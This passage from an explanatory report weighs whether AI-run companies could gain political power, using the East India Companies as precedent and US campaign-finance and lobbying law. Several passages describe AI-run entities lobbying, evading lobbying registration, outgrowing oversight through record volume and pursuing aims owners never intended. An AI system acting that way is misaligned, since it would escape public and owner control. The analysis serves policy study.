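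Some researchers compare a state that depends less on its citizens to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue. Elections might continue while politicians increasingly relied on AI to draft laws and explain them. Companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy in ways that made them richer still. Firms with human owners face the same incentives, so this could happen without AI-run entities. But human owners need food, air and a safe place to live, while an ownerless entity could lobby for land and electricity without needing any of those things.

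People would keep the vote, and votes can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. Most pensioners don't work or fight, yet politicians court them because they turn out in large numbers. The comparison is imperfect, since workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and AI companies would have no similar reason to support people. Voters who outnumber the owners of capital could still tax it, and the 2026 midterms suggest that they are willing to defy a rich industry.

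Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution would shift the problem to the state. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state for their living, but the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that government, business and culture would keep one another in check. Companies can use their money to influence the laws and public attitudes that might restrain them, as the tobacco industry did.

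The evidence on whether oil wealth hinders democracy is mixed. Michael Ross has argued since 2001 that it does. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway is the best-known democratic exception to the rentier pattern. It was already a democracy with a strong tax system when it found large oil fields in 1969. It created a state oil company three years later and eventually a public fund for the revenue. An AI-rich democracy could try to copy Norway, but it would have to pass the necessary laws while politicians still needed workers' taxes as well as their votes.

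## What do the chartered trading companies show about companies that govern?

The Dutch and English East India Companies show that a company can come to rule millions of people, and that the state behind it may need most of a century to take that power back. Both were chartered companies, which held trading monopolies from a state, and both also acquired powers of government. No country has offered an AI-run company an army or a monopoly. But the English company started without an explicit right to make war, so its history is a better guide than the Dutch company's to how much power a business can gain.

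### The Dutch company in Asia

In the late 1590s several Dutch companies competed to bring spices from Asia, which cut their profits. The Dutch Republic was also at war with the king of Spain and Portugal and wanted one company strong enough to fight. The government pushed the companies into merging, according to Nationaal Archief's *Introduction to the Archives of the Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie*.

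The Dutch East India Company's charter of 20 March 1602 gave it the sole right in the Dutch Republic, for 21 years, to sail to Asia round the Cape of Good Hope or through the Strait of Magellan (Reynders, 2009, *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*). The company could build forts, appoint governors and judges, keep soldiers, and make treaties in the name of the Dutch state. Its governors had to swear loyalty to both the state and the company.

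The company soon used these powers. In 1619 its governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, captured the port of Jayakarta on Java, burned it and built a new headquarters there called Batavia, now Jakarta. In 1621 Coen conquered the Banda Islands, then the only source of nutmeg and mace, because the islanders kept selling to other merchants. Of the about 15,000 people who had lived there, perhaps 1,000 remained. Company soldiers killed many of the others, and the rest starved, fled or became slaves. The company then brought in enslaved workers to grow the nutmeg. It also cut down clove trees across the Moluccas so that cloves grew only around Ambon, which it controlled.

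Shareholders paid for these wars but had little say in them. The charter let them withdraw their money after ten years, but the directors refused to return it, and the government backed the directors. Shareholders at first had no part in choosing directors, most of whom held their seats until they died. So the company had permanent capital and managers whom its owners could not remove, much like some of the AI-run entities that Bayern imagined.

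In the eighteenth century the Dutch East India Company's Asian business lost money every year, and sales in Europe covered the losses. War with Britain in 1780 stopped the fleets from coming home, and the company survived only on state guarantees. After the French invasion of 1795, a new Dutch government removed the directors and let the charter expire a few years later. The state took over the company's debts and colonies. Most of what is now Indonesia remained under Dutch rule until the 1940s.

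### From Bengal's trade to Bengal's taxes

Private merchants founded the English company, and Elizabeth I granted its charter in 1600. *The Rise of the Company-State*, an online history, contrasts this charter with the Dutch one, which explicitly allowed war and diplomacy. Charles II added the power to make war and peace with non-Christian rulers in 1661, and in 1668 he leased the company Bombay for £10 a year. In the 1680s the company attacked the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India. The company lost, and had to pay a fine and ask the emperor's pardon.

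By the 1750s the Mughal empire was breaking up. In 1757 Robert Clive, a company officer, defeated the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 men. The nawab's commander, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed with Clive to hold back his troops in return for becoming nawab. Once in power, he paid the company and its officers huge sums, including £234,000 to Clive. In 1765, after another company victory, the Mughal emperor gave the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, home to at least 20 million people. Clive expected a surplus of about £1.65 million a year.

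The company now used Indian taxes to pay soldiers, most of them Indian, who conquered more people to tax. Its army grew from about 18,000 men in 1763 to about 154,000 in 1805. In 1833 the historian and politician Thomas Macaulay told Parliament that the company commanded a larger army than the British government managed directly (the speech is excerpted on the website Book Excerptise). Bengal's people had no way to restrain their new rulers. A famine in 1769–70 killed at least a million people there, and up to ten million by older estimates, while the company kept collecting taxes.

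### The company in Parliament

The East India Company depended on politicians for its monopoly and paid them to protect it. In 1693 it spent nearly £90,000 on gifts to people in power. Two years later the House of Commons impeached the Duke of Leeds, a senior minister, over an alleged bribe of 5,000 guineas, but the case collapsed after a key witness left the country. Politicians also took money from the company openly. *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England* (Bogart, 2016) describes how kings and Parliament let rivals into the market and forced the company to lend them money to keep its privileges. The monopoly was not secure until the mid-eighteenth century.

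After the Bengal grant the company had much more to offer. It promised to pay the government £400,000 a year from 1767. Nearly a quarter of MPs held its shares at some point in the following years, and officers who had grown rich in India bought seats in the Commons. Parliament intervened only when the company ran out of money in 1772 and asked for a loan.

| Act | What led to it | What it changed |
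| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulating Act, 1773 | The company needed a £1.4 million rescue loan | Parliament named a governor-general and council for Bengal, and directors had to show ministers their letters from India |
| India Act, 1784 | Misrule in India, and the defeat of a stronger bill in 1783 | A Board of Control gave ministers the final say over government and war, while the company kept its trade and its power to hand out jobs |
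| Charter Act, 1813 | British manufacturers and ports wanted access to India | The company lost its monopoly of trade with India but kept the tea and China trade |
| Charter Act, 1833 | Merchants attacked the China monopoly | The company stopped trading and governed India on behalf of the Crown, and its shareholders got a fixed dividend out of Indian taxes |
| Government of India Act, 1858 | A rebellion in 1857 that began among the company's Indian soldiers | The Crown took over the territory and the army |

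The defeat of the 1783 bill shows the company's influence at its height. The bill would have put the company under commissioners chosen by Parliament, and it passed the Commons easily. The company campaigned against it, and King George III let members of the House of Lords know that he would consider anyone who voted for it an enemy. The Lords rejected the bill, and the king dismissed the government. The new prime minister, William Pitt, negotiated a milder law that the company could accept.

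According to Bogart, the company's Indian monopoly ended in 1813 partly because it was bringing in less customs revenue and partly because provincial manufacturers had gained influence. The company had also lost political connections when the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, was assassinated in 1812. Its opponents therefore needed a rival industry and some luck as well as good arguments.

Parliament's reforms decided who in Britain would govern India, but they gave Indians no control over their government. Ministers approved many of the conquests after 1784, and the Crown ruled India until 1947.

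### Did a business become a state?

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that the East India Company, by "a strange absurdity", treated governing as an appendix to trading. Edmund Burke, who led the prosecution of the former governor-general Warren Hastings, called it "a state in the disguise of a merchant" in 1788 (quoted in ProMarket). By then the company already ruled Bengal, and historians long treated the Battle of Plassey as the point at which it changed from a business into a government. In a review, Peers (2012) observed that most work on colonial rule in India had passed over the 150 years before the battle.

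Stern's *The Company-State* challenged that view, arguing that the East India Company was a political body long before the 1750s. In its early settlements it collected taxes, looked after public health and waged war, and its leaders had worked-out ideas about good government. Srivastava's *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* finds more of a change over time. In the records of 16,740 company meetings between 1678 and 1795, the company at first claims authority as a privilege from Crown and Parliament. As it grows through wars, it comes to claim that authority as its own right.

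Contemporaries of the Dutch company similarly disagreed about its relationship to the state. *The VOC as a Company-State*, a 2014 article on Dutch colonial expansion, compares three writers of the 1660s and 1670s. Pieter van Dam, the company's lawyer, saw it as an arm of the Dutch state overseas. The political writer Pieter de la Court saw it as a competitor of the state, and Pieter van Hoorn, an official in Batavia, saw it as a state in its own right.

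Stern's evidence makes it unlikely that the English company became a government by accident in 1757, because it had already run courts and raised taxes in port towns for decades. But ruling 20 million people is very different from ruling a few ports, and Srivastava's records suggest that the company's idea of its own rights changed as it came to rule more people. Small public functions, such as running a town or settling disputes, may therefore be early signs that a modern company is becoming a government.

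### Amsterdam or Batavia?

The Dutch East India Company came up in the debate over Argentina's plan for AI-run companies. Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026) reports that Milei, in a June 2026 article, credited the company's creation in 1602 with giving the world limited liability and releasing "capitalism's full potential". He wanted Buenos Aires to be for AI what Amsterdam was in the age of sail.

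Harari (2026), in *Se l’intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende*, the Italian translation of his Financial Times reply, answered that Jayakarta had felt the worst consequences of the Dutch invention. He wrote that historians call the Dutch company a "company-state" because it was a private business run for its shareholders, not for the people it ruled. He warned that countries granting legal personhood to AI could become "AI states", whose people might find it even harder to rebel. Milei's hope for a new Amsterdam risked producing a new Batavia. The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* added that Milei had left out the killings on Banda.

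Milei's official reply of 18 June, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), called the comparison vivid but inaccurate. The reply argued that the Dutch state "caused and allowed the abuse" by giving the company territory to administer, military force and the right to make treaties. It said an AI-run company would have none of these powers and could be dissolved or have its assets seized under the law.

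Milei is right about the Dutch charter, but this weakens his use of the precedent. If the company's power came from the state, so did much of its commercial success, since it began with a legal monopoly and won its spice trade by force. Limited liability was also less central in 1602 than he suggests. Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker (2013) find in *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation* that limited liability for the company's managers was not part of the original design and emerged later, as the company repaired flaws in its structure. The archives' guide instead dates the directors' protection from company debts to the charter itself.

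Harari's comparison also has a weakness. The company ruled Jayakarta, which it renamed Batavia, but it did not rule Amsterdam. Jayakarta's people never voted for the government that chartered the company. Argentina would be in Amsterdam's position because it would create the companies and collect the fees. The closer parallel to Batavia would be a poorer country where an Argentine AI-run company did business and the local government was too weak to stop it.

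### Testing the comparison

**Delegated power.** Milei also wrote that a legally incorporated company will never hold the monopoly of power that governments have. The English company was legally incorporated, and it came to hold that monopoly over much of India. Each step did rest on a grant from some state, as Milei's argument requires. But the emperor who granted the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes had just lost a war to it. A government can hand over public powers because it is weak, in debt or dependent on a supplier, and an AI-run company could be that supplier.

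The old charters also expired, whereas an ordinary modern company needs no renewal. Every renewal gave politicians a chance to demand money or changes. But renewal was a poor check in practice, because Dutch politicians mostly used it to win directors' seats for their own towns. Conditions in Asia hardly came up until late in the eighteenth century.

The comparison is weak on monopoly. The early Dutch companies competed so hard that they alarmed their investors, and only the state could end that competition. An AI-run company would have to win its customers, as Milei says. Even if it came to dominate a market, customers and rivals could leave without facing warships.

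The largest difference between the chartered companies and an AI-run company is that an AI-run company has no legal right to an army. Without soldiers, the English East India Company would have remained a tenant in a few Indian ports. Governments still hire private forces, though. In 2023 the Wagner Group, a private army that Russia had used in Ukraine, seized a military headquarters in Rostov and marched towards Moscow before its leader called off the mutiny. An AI-run contractor would pose a similar danger if a government gave it control of weapons.

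Distance slowed communication between the Dutch East India Company's directors and their officials in Asia. A routine question that officials in Batavia sent home in December reached the Netherlands the next August. A committee read it the following year, the directors approved a reply that summer, and the ships left with it in September, so the answer arrived more than two years after the question was sent. By contrast, a regulator could ask an AI-run company for its records and have them the same day.

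Distance made the chartered companies hard to oversee, and the volume of records may do the same for AI-run companies. The directors of the Dutch East India Company ordered Batavia to send six copies of every important document, but its clerks never managed it. The company's surviving Dutch archive takes up 1,277 metres of shelving. An AI-run company could produce more than that in an afternoon, and officials might learn as little from it as the directors did from Batavia, unless they had their own AI systems to read it.

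Officers of the chartered companies pursued private interests. English East India Company employees in India traded for themselves and accepted gifts, and Robert Clive went home with a fortune. Directors of the Dutch East India Company at first earned a 1 percent commission on the cost of fitting out ships, so they made more when the company spent more. An AI manager has no personal use for wealth, which removes this kind of corruption, but it may still pursue aims that its owners never intended.

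Greedy and quarrelsome officers also gave Parliament much of its information. William Bolts, whom the company had expelled from Bengal, published an attack on its rule in 1772. Philip Francis, who had fought a duel with Hastings, supplied Burke with material for the prosecution. Copies of one AI system would have no such grudges. The companies also needed many people, and the Dutch company sent nearly a million to Asia. Obedient machines would not rebel as the English company's soldiers did in 1857.

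An AI-run company could expand faster than the English East India Company did, at least where it needed little land or equipment. The English company won the Battle of Plassey 157 years after it was founded, and gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes eight years later. Parliament passed its first serious law on the company eight years after that, and ministers got the final say over Indian policy only in 1784.

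The timing of Parliament's interventions in the East India Company depended more on the company's troubles than on its misconduct. Parliament passed the 1773 Regulating Act alongside a rescue loan, and the Crown took over after the company's army rebelled. The Dutch state also gained control of the Dutch East India Company only after that company had run out of credit. An ownerless AI-run entity with large reserves might never need to ask a government for money, which would deprive the government of that opportunity to impose control.

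## Could an AI-run company lawfully lobby and spend money on elections?

An AI-run company in the United States could lawfully hire lobbyists and spend unlimited amounts on election advertising that it did not coordinate with a candidate. It could not give money directly to a candidate for federal office. These rules apply to every American company, whoever makes its decisions, but no American court seems to have decided whether they protect a company that no human owns or runs. Montana and Hawaii have passed laws that would deny almost all companies the power to spend on elections, and opponents are challenging both laws in court.

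### What American companies may do

Congress has banned companies from contributing to federal candidates since 1907. The kitchenware company could not give a Senate candidate $100 or lend the campaign its warehouse for free. It also could not pay an employee to make the donation, because federal law forbids giving money in someone else's name. Some states let companies give to candidates for state office.

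The Federal Election Commission (FEC) treats an LLC according to how it pays tax. An LLC that pays tax as a corporation falls under the ban on corporate contributions. If one person owns the LLC and pays the tax on its profits personally, its contribution counts as that person's own and is subject to the individual limit of $3,500 per candidate per election in 2025–26. These rules attribute the money to the LLC's members, so they fit Bayern's memberless LLC badly. An AI that controlled a thousand such LLCs might try to give $3,500 through each, though the FEC would have a good case for treating them as one donor using many names.

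A company can also set up a political action committee (PAC), which may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. The company pays the running costs, but the money for candidates must come from voluntary donations, mostly by shareholders, managers and their families. An ownerless company run by an AI would have none of these people to ask, though it could ask other employees, such as warehouse staff, up to twice a year.

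Independent expenditures have no limit. Political Wire's *Montana Tests a Novel Way Around Citizens United* (2026) cites CNBC's example of a corporation that spends $10 million this way to defeat a candidate. The company has to report the spending to the FEC and put its name on the advertisements, but it does not have to report which person or AI system decided to buy them.

### How companies won the right to spend

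In 1976 a Boston bank wanted to campaign against a proposed income tax on the Massachusetts ballot. State law barred companies from spending on ballot questions that did not materially affect their business. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down the law five to four. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the question was whether the law restricted speech that the First Amendment was meant to protect, not whether companies have the same speech rights as people. He reasoned that the value of speech in informing the public does not depend on who is speaking.

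The dissenters thought it mattered that states create companies. Justice Byron White argued that states give companies special advantages, such as limited liability and perpetual life, to help them make money, and that states may stop them from using that money to dominate politics. "The State need not permit its own creation to consume it," he wrote. Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that a company has only the powers its charter gives it and the protections it needs to use them, which for a business corporation do not include political speech.

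*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) extended the protection to elections for office. A conservative nonprofit corporation wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton, who was then running for president. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion, also five to four, held that the government needs a compelling reason to restrict political speech, whoever the speaker is. The majority accepted preventing corruption, meaning the exchange of money for political favours, as such a reason, but not stopping rich companies from distorting debate. It reasoned that spending does not corrupt if it is not coordinated with the candidate, so it struck down the ban on such spending by corporations. Eight of the nine justices upheld the disclosure rules.

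Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the $5,000 annual limit on gifts to political committees could not apply to groups that only spend independently. The judges reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can gifts that fund it. The case concerned gifts from individuals, but the FEC soon allowed companies to give these groups unlimited amounts too, and they became known as super PACs. The kitchenware company could therefore give a super PAC $10 million and leave the advertising to the super PAC's human staff.

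### Whose right is it?

The Supreme Court has given several reasons for protecting company speech and has not needed to choose between them. Kennedy's opinion in *Citizens United* sometimes treats a company as a speaker like any other, and sometimes calls companies "associations of citizens", which suggests that a company gets its rights from the people in it. *Bellotti* put more weight on the public's interest in hearing what companies say. These reasons all lead to the same result for an ordinary company, but they can lead to different results for an AI-run company.

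| Would a ban on election spending survive? | If the company itself holds the right | If the people in the company hold it | If the right protects listeners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-run firm that uses AI | No | No | No |
| Human-fronted entity | No | Probably not | No |
| Ownerless entity | No | Probably | No |
| AI as a legal person | Depends on whether the Constitution protects an AI | Yes | No |

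A court's reason for protecting corporate speech matters only for ownerless entities and AI legal persons. A human-fronted company has an owner who paid for the advertisement and approved it, perhaps without reading it. A court that protects corporate speech because companies are associations of citizens would have to decide whether an advertisement approved so carelessly is still the owner's speech. It would probably say yes, since people often sign letters and petitions they have not read.

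The only citizens in an ownerless entity are its employees, who work for wages and do not join in order to speak. *Citizens United* also assumed that shareholders who disliked a company's political spending could use their votes to stop it. *The problems Citizens United created support Hawaii's innovative solution* summarises a brief in which CREW, a Washington ethics watchdog, argues that the safeguards the Court relied on have failed. Human shareholders are a weak check in practice, but an ownerless company has no shareholders to object.

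Whether an AI that is a legal person could lobby and spend money on elections depends largely on the kind of personhood it has. Alexander and colleagues point out that under international law, the "legal identity" of human beings automatically brings freedom of conscience and speech. A legislature that instead gave an AI the kind of personhood companies have could leave out the right to campaign, though an American court might grant it anyway.

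The listener's interest in hearing speech protects the most speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled for Americans who wanted to receive communist propaganda by mail from abroad, and it did not need to decide whether the foreign publishers had any rights. The law professors Toni Massaro, Helen Norton and Margot Kaminski argued in 2017 that this focus on listeners makes it hard to exclude AI speech from First Amendment protection. But a right that exists for listeners may also allow rules that help them, such as a requirement to label advertisements.

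### What courts have made of machine speech

An AI that claimed free speech rights of its own would face the objection that it is not a person. A federal appeals court raised this objection in 1983 in a case about Blackie, a "talking" cat who performed for money on the streets of Augusta, Georgia. His owners objected to paying for a business licence, partly on free speech grounds. In a partly joking footnote, the judges wrote that Blackie "cannot be considered a 'person'" and so had no protection under the Bill of Rights.

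In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide to proceed. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. Conway was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The ruling left open whether AI output could be protected, and a chatbot's private conversation is quite different from a company's paid advertisement.

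*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) was a Supreme Court case about how social media platforms choose what to show. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether the First Amendment still protects a platform's choice if its owners hand the decision to an AI, which then works out for itself what counts as hateful content. She left the question open, and no other justice joined her opinion. The same doubt arises when an AI running a company decides by itself which senator the company should oppose.

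Courts have had less trouble with political content that a person makes using AI. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election material after a challenge by Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris. Because Kohls had chosen the video's message, the software was only a tool.

### Should legislators try a ban?

Supporters of a ban can accept *Citizens United* and still argue that its reasoning doesn't cover an ownerless AI-run entity. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in that case, wrote that corporations "have no consciences, no beliefs, no feelings, no thoughts, no desires". The majority could reply that the people in them do, but that reply doesn't work for an ownerless entity, because no one behind it earned the money and chose to spend it on politics, goes unheard if it stays silent, or has to live under the laws it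 campaigns for. A ban would mainly remove the money behind the entity's argument, since any citizen who agrees with it could still make it.

Opponents of a ban can answer that voters may need the information an AI-run company has. Suppose the kitchenware company knows that a proposed tax would close its warehouse and put 200 people out of work. Whether an AI or a person bought the advertisement doesn't affect whether the claim is true, and the candidate who proposed the tax would have a reason to want it off the air. A ban would also require officials to find out how organisations make decisions. If a charity with 50,000 members let software choose which races to spend on, an official would have to read its internal messages and decide whether its human staff had thought hard enough about the choices. A hostile official could use that power against any group.

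That objection is weaker against a ban that covers only ownerless entities, since an official could check whether a company has a human owner without investigating how it makes decisions. Such a ban would have the best chance in court, but it would be easy to avoid. A founder could install a cooperative owner, and the company would regain the full protection of an association of citizens. Stronger disclosure rules would cover companies with and without human owners, and would be consistent with the part of *Citizens United* that eight justices supported. Congress could require a political advertiser to state who owns it and whether an AI chose the message. A company could lie, but it would be breaking a rule that courts are likely to uphold.

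### Can an AI be a lobbyist?

An AI does not count as a lobbyist under American federal law, which helps an AI-run company more than it hurts it. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a lobbyist as an "individual" who is paid to make more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20 percent of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. A company has to register only if it has an employee who meets this test and it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. A lobbying firm has to register each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying.

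Suppose the kitchenware company's AI writes to all 535 members of Congress every week. Each email is probably a lobbying contact, since the Act covers electronic messages on behalf of a client. But the AI is not an individual, so no lobbyist has made the contact, and the company has nobody to register. This could still be true if a human approved the emails, since an owner who spends an hour a week doing so comes nowhere near 20 percent of a working week. The Act measures lobbying by the hours people spend on it, and AI lets a company lobby more without adding to those hours.

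If the company instead hires a lobbying firm, the firm must register within 45 days. Every quarter it must report its fees, the bills and issues it worked on, whether it contacted Congress, which federal agencies it contacted, and the names of its lobbyists. It must name the kitchenware company as its client, along with any outside organisation that pays more than $5,000 a quarter towards the lobbying and takes an active part in planning it. An AI is not an organisation, so the form would not show that one was giving the instructions.

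Congress could close much of this gap by counting messages as well as hours, and by requiring a company to register when its software does the lobbying. A ban on lobbying by AI-run companies would be harder to defend, because the First Amendment also protects the right to petition the government. The Supreme Court upheld mandatory disclosure by lobbyists in 1954, after interpreting the law narrowly.

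Britain has a wider gap because its statutory register covers only consultants who lobby for clients. A company that lobbies ministers for itself does not have to register, whether people or software do the work.

### Montana and Hawaii

Montana and Hawaii have tried to avoid the argument about speech by returning to Rehnquist's idea that a company has only the powers a state gives it. Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, developed the modern version. Under his approach, a state rewrites the list of powers it grants companies to leave out election spending, rather than forbidding them to speak, so that there is nothing for the right of free speech to protect.

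Hawaii acted first, with Act 11, which Governor Josh Green signed on 14 May 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Wing (2026), writing for a group that supports the law, explains in *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* that it removes the power to spend on candidates or ballot measures from corporations, LLCs, partnerships, nonprofits and similar entities. It applies equally to out-of-state companies that do business in Hawaii, and it exempts genuine news and commentary.

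Montana took longer. Campaigners first proposed to amend the state constitution, but the attorney general, Austin Knudsen, found the proposal legally insufficient, and the state's supreme court agreed in January 2026 (Mabie, 2026, *Montana Supreme Court upholds AG finding that ballot issue is legally insufficient*). They then proposed an ordinary law, Initiative 194. Business groups asked the same court to block it as vague and a violation of free speech. In April the judges unanimously dismissed the case without deciding whether the measure was constitutional, because they disfavour reviewing that question before a vote (Drew, 2026, *Montana Supreme Court dismisses constitutionality challenge to ‘The Montana Plan’ initiative*). On 3 November about 65 percent of voters approved the initiative in a state that Donald Trump had won by nearly 20 points.

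TriplePundit's *Montana, Michigan and More U.S. States Vote to Kick Big Money Out* (2026) describes how the law creates a class of "artificial persons", including companies, unions and nonprofits, that have no power to spend money on elections. This class includes an ownerless LLC even if nobody knows that an AI runs it, and would probably include an AI that a legislature had made a legal person.

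Opponents sued in federal court in both states:

| | Hawaii, Act 11 | Montana, Initiative 194 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Challengers | The Grassroot Institute, a think tank, in June, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in September | Nonprofit corporations and the Montana Republican Party, on election day |
| Judge | Leslie Kobayashi | William Mercer |
| Position in November 2026 | Kobayashi heard the first case in October and will decide the Chamber's request to pause the law from written arguments | Knudsen refuses to defend the law, and its sponsors have asked to defend it instead |

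Neither judge appears to have ruled by early December. The sponsors' request in Montana followed Knudsen's statement, reported by O'Neil (2026) in *Knudsen won’t defend I-194’s constitutionality*, that the initiative infringes free speech. The defence in Hawaii could weaken too, because the attorney general's term ends on 7 December. In *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, Fukumoto (2026) urges state senators to ask the governor's nominee, Matthew Dvonch, about the defence before they vote.

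The challengers have the stronger position under existing law. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a state may demand "the forfeiture of First Amendment rights" in return for the advantages of incorporation. In 2012 it also overturned, without a hearing, a Montana decision upholding the state's century-old ban on company election spending. Reason's *Hawaii's end run around ‘Citizens United’ faces a First Amendment roadblock* (2026) accuses Hawaii of relabelling speech as a power it can revoke. If a state can withhold the power to spend on elections, it could presumably also charter newspapers without the power to criticise the governor. Both laws exempt the news media, but under the powers theory a later legislature could drop the exemption.

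Defenders can reply that the state must still be neutral between viewpoints when it grants powers, and that these laws treat oil companies and environmental groups alike. They can also say that the Court has ruled only on laws that forbade companies to speak, never on a charter that lacked the power from the start. The distinction is real, though the five justices in the 2010 *Citizens United* majority would probably have thought it weak. Because the laws apply so broadly, they are also unpopular with groups far from big business. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026) stresses that Act 11 silences nonprofits and trade associations, and Honolulu Civil Beat's *Lines Drawn On Citizens United Might Surprise You* (2026) reports that its critics include both liberals and conservatives.

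The laws would work best against AI-run companies where no human takes the profits. An ownerless company that cannot spend on elections has no lawful way round the rule, since it cannot pay someone else to spend for it. The owner of a human-fronted company can take a dividend, ask the AI how to use it, and, as a private citizen, buy the advertisements the company could not. The laws would also reach a Delaware company only if it did business in the state that passed them, and a company that only bought online advertisements there might deny that it did. LoPucki argues that states competing for registration fees race towards "no meaningful regulation at all", so a state that depends on those fees is unlikely to copy Montana.

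A legislature creating a new type of company for AI, as Delaware is considering, could use a narrower version of the same idea and leave election spending out of the new type's powers from the start. A court might still object, but the restriction on speech would be far smaller, since existing charities and unions would lose nothing and founders who wanted to campaign could choose an ordinary company. The founders most interested in politics would do so, and the limit would not reach them.

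### Countries that ban or cap company donations

Many democracies do not share the American view of company money.

| Country | May a company give to a party or candidate? |
| --- | --- |
| Canada (federal) | No, only citizens and permanent residents may |
| France | No, since 1995 |
| Brazil | No, since a Supreme Court ruling in 2015 |
| India | Yes, up to 7.5 percent of its average profit over three years |
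| United Kingdom | Yes, without limit, if it is registered and does business there |
| Germany | Yes, without limit, but parties must promptly report gifts above €35,000 |

Brazil's judges reached nearly the opposite conclusion from *Citizens United*. They held that company donations violated the constitution, partly because the donations gave economic power too much weight in elections. Canada also limits independent spending, to a little over half a million Canadian dollars per group nationally during a campaign. Its Supreme Court upheld such limits in 2004, rejecting a challenge by Stephen Harper, who later became prime minister. The court reasoned that voters hear a wider range of views when the rich cannot drown out everyone else. American courts cite a similar concern for listeners to protect company spending.

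An AI-run company in Canada, France or Brazil therefore could not donate, whoever owned it, and courts there would not need to decide whether an AI has free-speech rights. The owner of a human-fronted company could still donate personally, but Canada and France cap personal donations at a few thousand dollars or euros a year, so this route is much more limited there than in Montana.

India's profit-based cap on donations would especially restrain new companies, which also cannot donate until they are three years old. The government removed the cap in 2017, letting loss-making companies donate, but the Supreme Court struck down that change in 2024, partly out of concern about shell companies set up only to donate. An AI able to register a thousand companies in a week could not use them to donate in an Indian election until they had earned real profits for three years.

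In Britain, shareholders must approve a company's political donations above £5,000 a year. If one of Bayern's pair of American LLCs owned the British kitchenware company, the shareholder voting on a donation would be an LLC that had promised to follow the AI, so the AI would both propose the donation and approve it.

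## Could the rules on foreign influence be extended to AI-run entities?

Congress could probably bar ownerless AI-run entities from spending on elections, for much the same reasons that it bars foreigners. It would have more trouble extending the ban to companies whose American owners let an AI decide how to spend, because *Citizens United* protects election spending by American companies. But federal law forbids foreigners to take part in a company's decisions about that spending, and an AI that chooses which candidates a company supports might count as a similar outsider.

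### The federal ban

In 1966 Congress barred agents of foreign governments and companies from giving to candidates, and in 1974 it extended the ban to most foreign citizens. A Senate committee later found that foreigners had in effect bought access to officials through gifts to parties during the 1996 campaign. In response, Congress banned them in 2002 from giving to parties and from making independent expenditures. The current law, *Contributions and donations by foreign nationals* (52 U.S.C. § 30121), covers federal, state and local elections and also forbids anyone to ask for or accept such donations.

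A "foreign national" is a foreign government, political party or company, or a foreign citizen who is not a lawful permanent resident of the United States. A company counts as American if it is organised under American law and has its main place of business in the United States, whoever owns its shares. An automated company registered in Argentina therefore could not spend on American elections, but its American subsidiary might be able to.

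Under an FEC regulation, 11 CFR 110.20, the foreign owners of such a subsidiary may not "direct, dictate, control, or directly or indirectly participate in the decision-making process" on its election spending. In 2006 the FEC let American companies with a foreign board member make donations, provided that only citizens and permanent residents made the decisions.

The FEC applies the rule strictly. Wheatland Tube, an American steel company, gave $1.75 million to a super PAC that supported Donald Trump. Barry Zekelman, the Canadian chief executive of its parent company, had discussed the donations with Wheatland's president, an American who claimed to have decided independently. According to LexBlog, the FEC rejected this defence because a foreigner may not take part in the decision even if a citizen has the "final say".

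The 2006 condition already restricts some AI-run companies. If an American company with a foreign board member let an AI control its political budget, no citizen or permanent resident would make the decision, so the company could not rely on the FEC's opinion. The condition does not apply to an American-owned company with an American board.

### Why a country may exclude outsiders

Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer working in New York on a temporary visa, wanted to print flyers supporting Barack Obama's re-election and hand them out in Central Park. Asenath Steiman, a medical resident with Canadian and Israeli citizenship, wanted to give money to Republicans. They sued the Federal Election Commission, arguing that the ban on election spending by foreign nationals violated their right to free speech. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, wrote the opinion rejecting their claim in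 *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission* (2011). The Supreme Court affirmed the result in 2012 without a full opinion.

The Supreme Court had already let governments bar foreigners from voting, serving on juries, and working as police officers, probation officers or public school teachers. Kavanaugh drew from these cases the principle that a political community may reserve the activities of self-government for its own members. He reasoned that spending money to influence voters is at least as close to self-government as working as a probation officer. The ban therefore passed strict scrutiny, the test that courts normally apply to limits on political speech. Under that test, the government must show that it has a compelling reason for the limit and that the limit goes no further than necessary.

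Bluman and Steiman pointed out that children and American companies cannot vote either, yet may spend money on campaigns. Kavanaugh answered that both belong to the American political community, while the ban concerned people outside it. He also accepted the exemption for permanent residents, who have a long-term stake in the country and can serve in its armed forces. But he wrote that temporary residents have "primary loyalty to other national political communities".

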